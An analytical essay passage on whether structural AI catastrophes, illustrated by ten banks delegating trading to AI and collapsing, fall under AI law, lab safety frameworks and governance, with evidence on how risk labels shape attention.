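| Condition | Does the collapse meet it? |
|---|---|
| A frontier model | Only if the banks' systems run on one, as a specialised trading model wouldn't count |
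| A material contribution | Probably |
| More than $1 billion in damage | Yes, if depositors lose that much, but a fall in share values doesn't count |
| A single incident | Probably, if the crash takes an afternoon |
| One of the three acts | No |

The last condition excludes the collapse from the law. The banks' systems act without meaningful oversight, but making bad trades and bad loans isn't a crime. If one of the systems had lied to obtain money, that might count as theft by false pretence, and the same loss could then fall under the law. The causal wording is less of an obstacle, because "materially contribute" seems looser than the but-for test. A supplier probably couldn't escape the law just by pointing to the nine banks that used someone else's model.

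Gradual disempowerment is further outside the law's scope because it involves no single incident. The law also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", which would rule out much of what a government might do with AI once it no longer needed its citizens' taxes.

The legislature's findings help explain the gap. They describe catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", which is almost exactly the division into misuse and accidents that Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticised in 2019. The law's annual review is unlikely to close the gap. Every year, starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it isn't required to do the same for "catastrophic risk".

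New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, originally covered "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, before that definition took effect, and that the law comes into force on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article and uses "catastrophic risk" instead. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that New York and California now share one definition, so the collapse of the ten banks falls outside both laws for the same reason.

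This is a little odd in New York, because the office that will administer the law is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. A developer could tell that office everything the law requires without mentioning that ten banks had handed their trading to its model. However, in its annual reports, which begin in 2028, the office can include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the law.

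The amended law also preserves a developer's right to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a harm. After a structural catastrophe, an AI supplier could blame the banks, their supervisors or perhaps competition itself, and each claim would be partly true.

### "Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's definition looks more promising. *Article 3* defines systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely along the value chain, from the model's developer to the businesses and people who use it.

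This definition doesn't require a single incident, a crime or a minimum number of deaths. A financial collapse would harm society as a whole, and a model that ten banks use has certainly spread along the value chain. Bank supervisors would also call the danger systemic, but they use the word differently, to mean that trouble at a few institutions can bring down the rest.

The word "specific" is hard to apply. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. To apply the Act to the ten banks, a lawyer would therefore need to run the substitution test with an older model in place of the contractors. The danger may be specific to the most advanced models if only they trade well enough to make delegation worthwhile, but it isn't if the banks could have been just as tempted to use a model from three years ago and that model could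 have failed in the same way.

This test works better for new weapons than for structural harms, which tend to come from wide adoption. People often adopt a technology widely only after it has become cheap and no longer counts as advanced. A danger could therefore fall outside the definition just as more banks began to create it.

The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, and the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter want the chapter read narrowly. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have these obligations. They asked the European Commission to state that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. That would spare smaller developers a lot of paperwork, but it would also exclude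 a collapse caused by ten ordinary models.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. None of these covers the case of the ten banks. "Loss of control" comes closest in name, but every banker can still switch the system off.

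Developers must also look for other systemic risks. The types listed in the Code's appendix include risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society more broadly (European Commission, 2025). ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes as examples. Banking is a critical sector, and a state that stopped answering to its citizens would harm democratic processes. Structural catastrophes can therefore count as systemic risks under the Code, provided they also meet the requirement to be "specific".

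But each developer assesses the risks "stemming from" its own model. Suppose ten suppliers each serve one bank. Each supplier could truthfully tell the Commission that its model can't bring down the financial system, because one bank's delegation could never do that alone. The Commission would then get no warning of the risk from all ten together. The Code does allow a broader assessment, since it defines a source of systemic risk as something that may act "alone or in combination with other factors", but a supplier would need to know what the other nine were doing to carry one out.

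An essay on AI risk management from the Knight First Amendment Institute criticises most current frameworks for this reason. It argues that even if each company reduces the hazards of its own component, overall harm may not fall. After Hurricane Katrina, attention to the broken levee led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, although run-down public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. The essay recommends starting from the harm and working back to everything that produces it. It also recommends that organisations using AI assess how they use it rather than systemic risks. For the ten banks, that would be good advice only if somebody else, such as a central bank, assessed the whole system.

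The European rules may do more after a collapse than before one, because a developer might have to explain a collapse that it had no clear duty to foresee. The Act counts an incident as serious if it "directly or indirectly" leads to serious harm to property, even without a malfunction. Under the Code, a developer has 15 days to report such harm once it learns that its model was involved, and two days if the model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer must describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause. The report is not an admission of wrongdoing under the Code, which is sensible because a developer can help cause a harm without deserving blame for it.

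### Banking and competition law

Banking law could also reach the ten banks. If they were large banks in ten euro area countries, the European Central Bank would supervise all of them directly, and it can restrict a bank's activities when they threaten its soundness. In the invented case, no such authority exists. Elsewhere, supervisors from the main financial centres agree on common standards in the Basel Committee, but the committee can't force a country to apply them. It would be a natural place for five supervisors to negotiate a ban, so it would be harder for them to excuse inaction by saying they had nowhere to meet.

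Other European rules would cover parts of the problem. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to manage their dependence on technology suppliers and lets authorities oversee the suppliers they designate as critical. That could address the risk from ten banks sharing one model, but it is less suited to ten different models that react alike. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, which include scoring people's creditworthiness, require human oversight. They would affect some of the banks' lending but not their trading.

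Competition law is less help. It prohibits agreements between competitors, and the ten banks never made one. Each looked at what the others were doing and decided for itself. Competition law could even get in the way of a solution. If the banks agreed on which five of them could use AI, that would be an agreement between competitors to limit who may cut costs. They might win an exemption by showing that customers benefited, but a cautious lawyer would probably advise them not to try. A cap imposed by supervisors would largely avoid this problem.

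Excluding financial collapse from AI law may therefore not matter very much, because officials with money, data and legal powers already regard financial stability as their job. Gradual disempowerment has no equivalent of a bank supervisor. An economics ministry, an electoral commission and a competition authority would each see part of it, but none would have a duty to assess the whole. If AI law also excludes it, there could easily be no one responsible for it.

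### What the laboratories plan for

Google DeepMind's safety plan, by Shah and colleagues, groups risks from AI by the kind of work that would reduce them. Misuse calls for security, monitoring and limits on access, while misalignment calls for better training and oversight. Structural risks have no such shared remedy, because each often needs its own approach. The plan explicitly leaves them out of scope but still lists them as one of the four main areas of risk from AI, so it gives some support both to calling them AI risks and to calling them failures of governance.

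The plan also leaves out mistakes. Shah and colleagues say that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well for AI. But they don't point to any established practice that already handles structural risks.

They do argue that their technical work will help regulators. If developers can train models to pursue any target they choose, regulators can require models to follow rules that are too vague to write as computer code. This could help financial supervisors, who can't easily define when selling becomes a stampede because selling in a falling market is sometimes right. They could instead require every trading system to return decisions to people when other systems seem to be selling for the same reason. Banks would give up less under this rule than under a ban, so supervisors might find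 it easier to agree on.

Somebody would still have to write the rule and persuade enough countries to adopt it. Anyone else with a target in mind could also use the technique, including a government that wanted obedient police. In the case of gradual disempowerment, better alignment might therefore help the state more than its citizens.

In the plan, Shah and colleagues expect structural risks to build up slowly, but they also find it plausible that AI will speed up AI research so much that people have very little calendar time to notice problems and react. Developers might cope by handing more safety work to AI, but legislatures would still need months to pass a law, and treaties would still take years.

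Other laboratories' frameworks have also relied on testing individual models for dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. To qualify for tracking, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The collapse of the ten banks is severe and fast enough to qualify, and "net new" is close to the substitution test, but the risk is hard to measure. A simulation with many trading agents, like those the Bank of England is running, might reveal it, but a test of one model wouldn't.

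Competition does appear in these frameworks, mostly as a reason to loosen them. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. The tenth banker reasons in the same way. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. The new version describes the collective-action problem honestly but doesn't solve it.

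### Changing the AI or adapting to it

People who see structural catastrophes as AI risks will probably want to change the AI, by testing it, aligning it or restricting who can have it, while people who see them as governance failures will look instead at the institutions around it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early account of this choice, distinguishes interventions that change which capabilities exist and who has them from adaptation, which reduces the harm from capabilities that have already spread. Climate policy is similarly divided between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

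Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five stages, and each offers a chance to intervene. The last three correspond to what they call avoidance, defence and remedy:

| Stage | What happens | A possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a trading model | Train it not to follow the herd |
| Diffusion | Ten banks buy it | Sell it to no more than five |
| Use | The banks stop reviewing its decisions | Avoidance: a cap on unreviewed delegation |
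| Initial harm | All the systems sell at once | Defence: automatic trading halts |
| Impact | Families lose their savings | Remedy: deposit insurance |

The cap of five counts as adaptation because it leaves the AI as it is and changes how banks may use it. A public-spirited supplier could get the same result by refusing to serve a sixth bank, but another supplier might serve that bank instead. This problem gets worse as AI becomes cheaper to build. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and note that two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Controlling suppliers is feasible when there are only a few, but may be neither feasible nor desirable when there are hundreds.

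One of the paper's three examples closely resembles the case of the ten banks. Institutions rely more and more on AI because each decision to do so looks efficient, and nobody intends any harm. Eventually AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale, and nobody can oversee it effectively. The suggested responses include limits on automation until systems have proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials of new medicines. They also include powers to remove harmful AI decision-makers, much as competition authorities break up cartels. Bernardi and colleagues offer these responses to show how their framework works and don't claim that any of them would succeed.

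They use "resilience" for a society's capacity to adapt, meaning its ability to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and carrying them out. They say this requires, among other things, institutions that can solve collective-action problems. That makes adaptation an awkward strategy for structural catastrophes, because it needs the same institutions whose absence allows those catastrophes to happen.

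In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience over restriction, which would keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands. They think restriction is brittle because it depends on one chokepoint. If somebody finds a much cheaper way to train models, the restriction fails, and a society that relied on it has no other defense. Their main examples are cyberattacks and biological weapons, where defenders can prepare for an attacker. The ten banks are different because the people who need protection are also creating the danger.

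Still, the essay offers a useful way to judge how drastic a remedy is. Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention more extraordinary if it acts before harm has occurred, if it burdens people who aren't directly responsible, and if it bypasses the normal processes of government. An early cap on the banks has only the first feature, because it restricts the firms whose choices would cause the collapse and supervisors could impose it through ordinary rules. A ban on the supplier's model would also burden people who aren't directly responsible, and an emergency decree could have all three features. Those who prefer the governance label can fairly say their remedy for the banks is more modest.

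Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why governments neglect resilience. It needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and the US government has become bad at all three because veto points have accumulated over decades. Restrictions on AI companies are more tempting because the president can impose them alone and because they burden the companies that create the risk. Resilience is the more modest remedy, but it may also be the one governments are least able to deliver.

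### How resilience could backfire

Some kinds of resilience need no international agreement. Each supervisor could make its own bank hold more capital, so that a collapse hurt it less. Suppose all ten do this, and ignore what the capital costs. The effect depends on how far the loss falls:

| Each bank's loss in a collapse | Would a sixth bank delegate? | Total for the banks if all ten delegate |
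|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | −70 |
| 4 | No | −10 |
| 2 | Yes | +10 |

Cutting the loss from 10 to 4 is worthwhile. It makes the worst outcome much milder, and five banks delegating is still stable because the sixth would gain 3 and lose 4. But if the loss falls to 2, the sixth bank has a net gain of 1 from delegating, and so does every bank after it. All ten then delegate whatever the others do, and the collapse becomes certain.

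The banks wouldn't mind a collapse very much, since they would still make 10 between them. But if it costs their depositors another 100, the banks and depositors together end up 90 worse off than if no bank had delegated. A cap of five delegating banks would have left them 15 better off. One well-protected bank is enough to cause the collapse, because once five others have delegated, it can profit by becoming the sixth, which ruins the rest.

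Resilience can still be a good idea, but protecting the institutions that take a risk is different from protecting everyone else, and may need to come with limits on what those institutions do. Bank regulators similarly learned that rescues can encourage further recklessness.

### Agreed limits on capability

Other measures make sense whether structural catastrophes are called AI risks or failures of governance. Developers can learn from reports of serious incidents how their models behave, and governments can learn where rules are missing. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people who disagree about whether AI is a normal technology still support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, though the federal government has been slow to act on these measures.

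A more ambitious measure would be an agreement among laboratories to cap their models' capabilities until adequate safeguards exist. This measure fits the view of structural catastrophes as both AI risks and failures of governance, because it would restrict what models can do but would work only if competing laboratories acted together.

An agreement like this would need a measure of capability that everyone accepts. One possible measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

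Perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it one half has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

Such a limit would have a loophole. Laboratories also use reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks and receiving rewards. This can make a model much better at useful work without making it better at predicting text, so a laboratory could stay within the limit while its models grew more powerful.

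The agreement could depend on this. If each laboratory would gain by cheating, the others have to be able to detect it. If laboratories could meet a perplexity limit without slowing down, the limit would be as ineffective as a cap on delegation that a bank could meet by having one employee approve 2,000 trades an hour. Competition law could also be a problem, because the laboratories would be rivals agreeing to hold back their products, and they might need a government's approval.

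Even a perfect measure would leave much structural risk in place. The ten banks could ruin themselves with AI that is only a little cheaper and faster than their staff. Gradual disempowerment could also happen under a limit that only stopped AI from far exceeding human ability. Such a limit would still allow AI that matches people at nearly every job, and a government with enough of that AI could do without its taxpayers.

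## Evidence on whether the label distorts priorities

Current AI laws and safety plans would do little to stop the ten banks. This may be because people who think of a danger as an AI risk look for something wrong with the AI. Or perhaps governments and companies would neglect this danger whatever they called it, because it is hard to deal with and few of them would benefit from trying.

### Four predictions

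Critics of each label think it sends effort to the wrong place. Their claims are easier to test as predictions:

| Label | Claimed distortion | What we should see if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | Money goes to technical work and AI companies | Funders pay for more research on models, and less on institutions, when they call the same problem an AI risk |
| AI risk | Present harms lose attention | People who hear about future AI catastrophes worry less about bias, scams or job losses |
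| Governance failure | Nobody owns the problem | Fewer organisations accept a duty to deal with it |
| Governance failure | Ordinary institutions seem good enough | People support fewer new measures |

All four claims are about the difference the label makes. Suppose funders would spend 80% of their money for the ten banks on better models if they called the collapse an AI risk, and 75% if they called it a governance failure. Technical work would get most of the money either way, and the label would account for only five percentage points. Critics usually offer evidence that technical work dominates spending on AI risk, but that isn't enough to show that the label is the cause.

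### Stone's causal stories

The political scientist Deborah Stone gave a good reason to expect labels to matter in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, published in Political Science Quarterly (1989). Stone argued that people in politics fight over the cause of a problem because the winning account settles who deserves blame, who has to pay and who gains the authority to fix it. She sorted these accounts by whether someone acted on purpose and whether they intended the result. The collapse of the ten banks could fit any of the four types:

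| Type of story | Action | Result | How someone might tell it about the banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Purposeful | Intended | Bankers knowingly gambled with their depositors' savings |
| Inadvertent | Purposeful | Unintended | Bankers wanted lower costs and got a crash |
| Mechanical | Unguided | Intended | Machines carried out what their owners had told them to do |
| Accidental | Unguided | Unintended | Markets crash now and then, as storms happen |

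*Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter, gives hurricanes as an example of an accidental cause and companies that put profits before pollution control as an example of an intentional one. Campaigners usually try to move a problem out of the accidental category, because an accidental cause leaves them nobody to sue, and the people they accuse try to move it back.

Stone also thought that complex explanations, which spread the cause across a whole system, were of little use in politics because they leave nobody to hold responsible and no obvious place to intervene. "Structural risk" is an explanation of this kind. "Governance failure" is more useful if it refers to a particular regulator, but hardly better if "governance" means everyone.

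Her theory also suggests that people choose labels to suit priorities they already have. AI laboratories can ask for money to fix an AI risk, and supervisors can ask for more staff to prevent a governance failure, though supervisors may first have to admit that they failed. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced at the same time that the institute would focus on serious security risks and not on bias. The same ministers chose the new name and the new priorities, so this is not evidence that the name caused the change.

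Sometimes policy doesn't follow the story. *Measles, Media and Memory* applied Stone's types to decades of measles coverage in two American newspapers. After the vaccine arrived, journalists at first treated measles as an accident of nature that people could now avoid. Later they blamed inadvertent causes, such as parents who didn't understand vaccination and politicians who cut budgets without realising that disease would spread. Later still they blamed people who deliberately spread or believed misinformation. Federal programmes nevertheless expanded, and states gave local authorities more power to require vaccination, even though Stone associated intentional stories about individuals with conservatives, which would suggest a smaller role for government. This is one disease, and legislators don't take all their ideas from newspapers, but it is a decent counterexample to the view that controlling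 the story is enough to control policy.

### News stories and blame

The political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished episodic television stories, which show a particular case, such as one family that can't pay its heating bill, from thematic stories, which describe a general trend, such as rising poverty. In *How Citizens Think about National Issues* (1989), people from Suffolk County, New York, completed questionnaires before and after watching videotapes about poverty, racial inequality, crime and terrorism. Iyengar separated responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for treating it.

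Television relied mostly on episodic stories. Iyengar (1996), in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, concluded that such stories led viewers to hold private individuals responsible for problems like poverty and terrorism, and hid the connection between those problems and what political leaders had done or failed to do. In the 1986 General Social Survey, a large American poll, the amount of public assistance people thought a poor family should get also varied with how the question described the family.

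*Participatory Research to Build Narrative Power* (2026), a more recent experiment, gives an idea of how large such effects can be. About 1,580 people in four groups answered questions about problems with American health care. The average score for blaming patients was 2.33 in the control group and 2.05 among people who had seen a narrative about unaffordable care. The difference, about a quarter of a standard deviation, is real but fairly small, and most people's answers would have overlapped with those of the control group.

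A different narrative, about the complexity of the health system, seemed to make people slightly less willing than the control group to take part in activities for social justice. The difference was 0.18 points and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.063). The result fits Stone's view that complex explanations give people little to act on, and it may count against using the word "structural", but it is weak evidence.

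An episodic report on the banks might follow one reckless banker or one runaway trading system, while a thematic report would describe competition among banks and the lack of a cap. A journalist could write either kind under either label. Iyengar's work therefore gives more reason to worry about how journalists cover a collapse than about which label it gets.

### Do stories of extinction crowd out present harms?

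The second prediction has had the most direct test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people. In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ only in subject.

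If the distraction claim were right, people who had read about existential risk should have taken immediate harms less seriously. These are the estimated effects on their views of immediate harms:

| Study, all in 2024 | Participants | Can AI cause them? (1 to 5) | How likely are they? (1 to 10) | How big would the impact be? (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 3,000 in the US | +0.18 | | |
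| May | 3,000 in the US and UK | | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June | 4,800 in the US | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

Five of the six estimates are positive, the opposite of what distraction would produce. The exception is the drop of 0.42 in May. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, some will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the May drop was borderline significant (P = 0.051), and only the February estimate of +0.18 was clearly significant.

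The June study didn't replicate the drop. Its estimate was +0.11 (P = 0.45), which implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in May looks unlikely for that sample. The two studies differed, though. Half the participants in May were British, and each person rated one statement of each kind, whereas in June everyone rated all of them. The headlines did raise people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but participants still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, and more likely to do so.

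This is fairly strong evidence that ordinary readers don't have a fixed amount of worry. But a legislature's time is limited, and a week spent on one bill can't be spent on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The same review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

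Swoboda and colleagues also examined the institutional version of the distraction argument. They asked whether political leaders had turned towards future AI, whether talk of existential risk had caused this, and whether such a focus could take effort away from current harms. They found the argument largely unsupported, since attention to immediate concerns had not fallen and in some cases had grown alongside discussion of existential risk. Growth in both doesn't fully rule out distraction, because attention to present harms might have grown faster without the competition. Still, people who claim that distraction is happening should be able to identify a harm that lost attention.

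Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talk of extinction has failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger with their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They work for organisations that want to mobilise people about AI, so they have both experience of the question and a stake in it. If they are right, talk of extinction may be too weak to distract many people from other problems. The phrase "governance failure" might mobilise people no better, since few connect it with their own lives either.

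Iyengar changed the kind of story people read, and Hoes and Gilardi changed which dangers people read about, so neither study tested the two labels in dispute. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis also suggests that structural catastrophes fit poorly into a choice between existential and immediate risks.

Researchers could test this directly at low cost. They could describe the ten banks to officials and grant-makers, tell half the participants that the collapse is an AI risk and the other half that it is a governance failure, and ask everyone to divide a budget of 100 between research on models and better supervision. If the answers had a standard deviation of 20, a study of about 500 participants would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 5 between the two groups.

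### Drivers or cars

In the United States, people changed their minds about the cause of road deaths in the 1960s, and the law changed soon afterwards. Until then, safety campaigns mostly urged drivers to be more careful, with the car industry's support. Some engineers and doctors had argued for years that cars themselves made crashes deadlier than they needed to be, for example when a rigid steering column struck the driver's chest. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader took up this argument in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which Stone later cited as a book that changed the accepted story about a problem.

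The next year, Congress passed two laws that acted on the new explanation without dropping the old one. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act let the federal government set safety standards for new cars. The first standards, for cars made from 1968, required seat belts and steering columns that absorbed the force of a crash. The Highway Safety Act pushed states to run safety programmes covering drivers and roads.

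The change of story probably helped to pass the first law, but other events helped too. Annual road deaths had risen from about 36,000 in 1961 to about 51,000 in 1966. General Motors had also hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing. Without the rise in deaths or the investigation, the book might have achieved much less.

The number of lives saved by the new focus on car design is even harder to estimate. Deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from about 5.5 in 1966 to about 3.3 in 1980. But the rate had already fallen from about 24 in 1921 to about 5 in 1961, while campaigners still concentrated on drivers. A lower national speed limit and the oil crisis also reduced deaths in 1974. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the car safety standards had not reduced total deaths, because drivers in safer cars took more risks.

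Later estimates were much more favourable. Charles Kahane, of the federal road safety agency, calculated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology had saved more than 600,000 lives since 1960, over half of them through seat belts. But only about one American driver in seven wore a belt in the early 1980s. More drivers wore them after states began to require it, starting with New York in 1984. Belts could save lives only if car makers installed them and drivers wore them, so neither the old account nor the new one was sufficient by itself.

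Nader's argument was closer to "AI risk" than to "governance failure", because it turned attention from drivers to cars and their makers. It led to a regulator with new powers. This is only one case, but it is evidence against the fear that calling something a risk from a technology makes people forget about governance. It is also evidence against the fear that focusing on a technology distracts people from how it is used, since campaigns against drunk driving became much stronger in the 1980s, well after Americans had accepted that car design mattered.

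### What the largest companies admit

The best recent evidence on attention comes from *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies (the top 100 and a random 100 from the next 900). It recorded which of the MIT AI Risk Repository's 24 risks each company acknowledged. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it was doing nothing about it. A language model coded passages from 539 documents, and people checked the results.

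Almost a third of the top 100 acknowledged no AI risk of any kind. Saeri and colleagues estimate that among the top 1,000 the figure is 62%. The risks most relevant to structural catastrophes did badly:

| Risk | Acknowledged by the 100 largest companies |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Governance failure | 7% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% |
| AI misalignment | 2% |
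| Multi-agent risks | 1% |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% |
| Power centralisation | 0% |

None of the 39 financial companies in the full sample acknowledged multi-agent risks or loss of human agency, two of the categories that fit the ten banks. Companies also did not say more about the risks that experts in the earlier Delphi study had rated most severe. The correlation between severity rating and how much companies said was slightly negative (−0.16, 95% interval −0.54 to 0.28).

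Companies seem to neglect structural risks, but it is hard to attribute this to the label. All 24 risks are listed as AI risks, so the label can't explain why 41% of companies mention discrimination and none mentions competition. Misalignment doesn't seem to have crowded out the structural risks either, because companies hardly mention it. Even among the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, only two acknowledged misalignment, while 11 acknowledged discrimination.

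Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies report risks to their own finances and neglect risks to markets, institutions and the public. Their results fit this reasonably well. In sectors that experts considered extremely vulnerable to the devaluation of human creativity, 67% of companies acknowledged that risk, compared with 17% in moderately vulnerable sectors. Across all risks, each additional point of vulnerability on a five-point scale was associated with a 7.4 percentage point increase in the chance that a company acknowledged the risk. Companies that experts considered more responsible for a risk were no more likely to mention it.

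However, a company may manage a risk without mentioning it in public documents, or mention it and do nothing. At least three of the top 100 companies reported measures against AI risks without acknowledging any particular risk. The search used AI keywords, so it could also have missed a bank that discussed herd selling as an ordinary market risk. Labels might therefore affect the count even if they didn't affect what the bank did. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't listed companies when it was drawn up.

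### Counting papers and grants

Research papers give some support to the first prediction. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five leading AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release. They paid less attention to problems that appear after release, such as bias, and there were large gaps in areas including finance and health care. Structural risks arise almost entirely after release, so this pattern makes it less likely that the companies will study them.

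In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by approach. Multi-agent safety was one of three areas with few papers or none, and they didn't expect companies' incentives to work on it to grow much. But they counted only research meant to prevent large-scale misuse or accidents, so they would probably have left out any papers on how to stop competition between banks from causing a crash. This narrow definition of safety could have hidden structural work from the count, though it couldn't have stopped companies from doing that work.

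Money is harder to trace, because funders seldom report spending on structural risks separately. Two British programmes allow a rough comparison. In 2024 the government announced £8.5 million for research on systemic AI safety, including work on how society could withstand failures in areas such as finance. In 2025 its AI Security Institute and several partners launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. The alignment fund was nearly twice as large, which is consistent with the concern that technical work gets most of the money. But both programmes belonged to the same institute, so officials who thought in terms of AI safety were still willing to pay for research on institutions. Two programmes from one country can't show how either budget would have differed under another label.

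### Label, difficulty or incentives

If the label causes people to neglect structural AI catastrophes, renaming the problem should increase attention even when nothing else changes. If the problem's difficulty causes the neglect, researchers should avoid it under any name and work on whatever parts they can measure. If incentives cause the neglect, attention should rise when somebody has to pay for the harm or report on it.

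Some evidence suggests that structural risks are neglected because they are hard to address. Google DeepMind's safety plan classifies them as AI risks but still leaves them out because they have no shared remedy. To study the ten banks, a laboratory would need their cooperation or a convincing simulation, and a new label would probably not make either easier to get.

The evidence that incentives affect priorities is better. Saeri and colleagues cite research on British listed companies, which cut their carbon emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government required them to report emissions in their annual reports. This happened without a new label for climate change. A similar duty to report on AI might draw attention to risks that companies now leave out, and Saeri and colleagues propose requiring companies that deploy AI to report on multi-agent risks.

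The strongest evidence that labels cause neglect comes from laws and research plans that define AI risk narrowly. California's law, for example, does not cover the ten banks. The cause of that gap is the narrow definition, not the term itself, and either a broader definition or a separate law about delegation by banks would fix it.

A new label would not change the banks' payoffs. It might change what bankers expect of one another, but that would rarely be enough to change their decisions. Delegating leaves a bank 7 worse off if exactly five others delegate and 3 better off otherwise, so a bank should refuse to delegate only if it thinks the chance of exactly five is more than 30%. If the other nine decide independently and are all equally likely to delegate, that chance is at most 26%, so all ten would still delegate after a warning that made each banker expect slightly more caution from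 the others. A rule that made each bank disclose that it had delegated before another could do so would work better, because a bank that saw that five others had delegated would have a reason not to.
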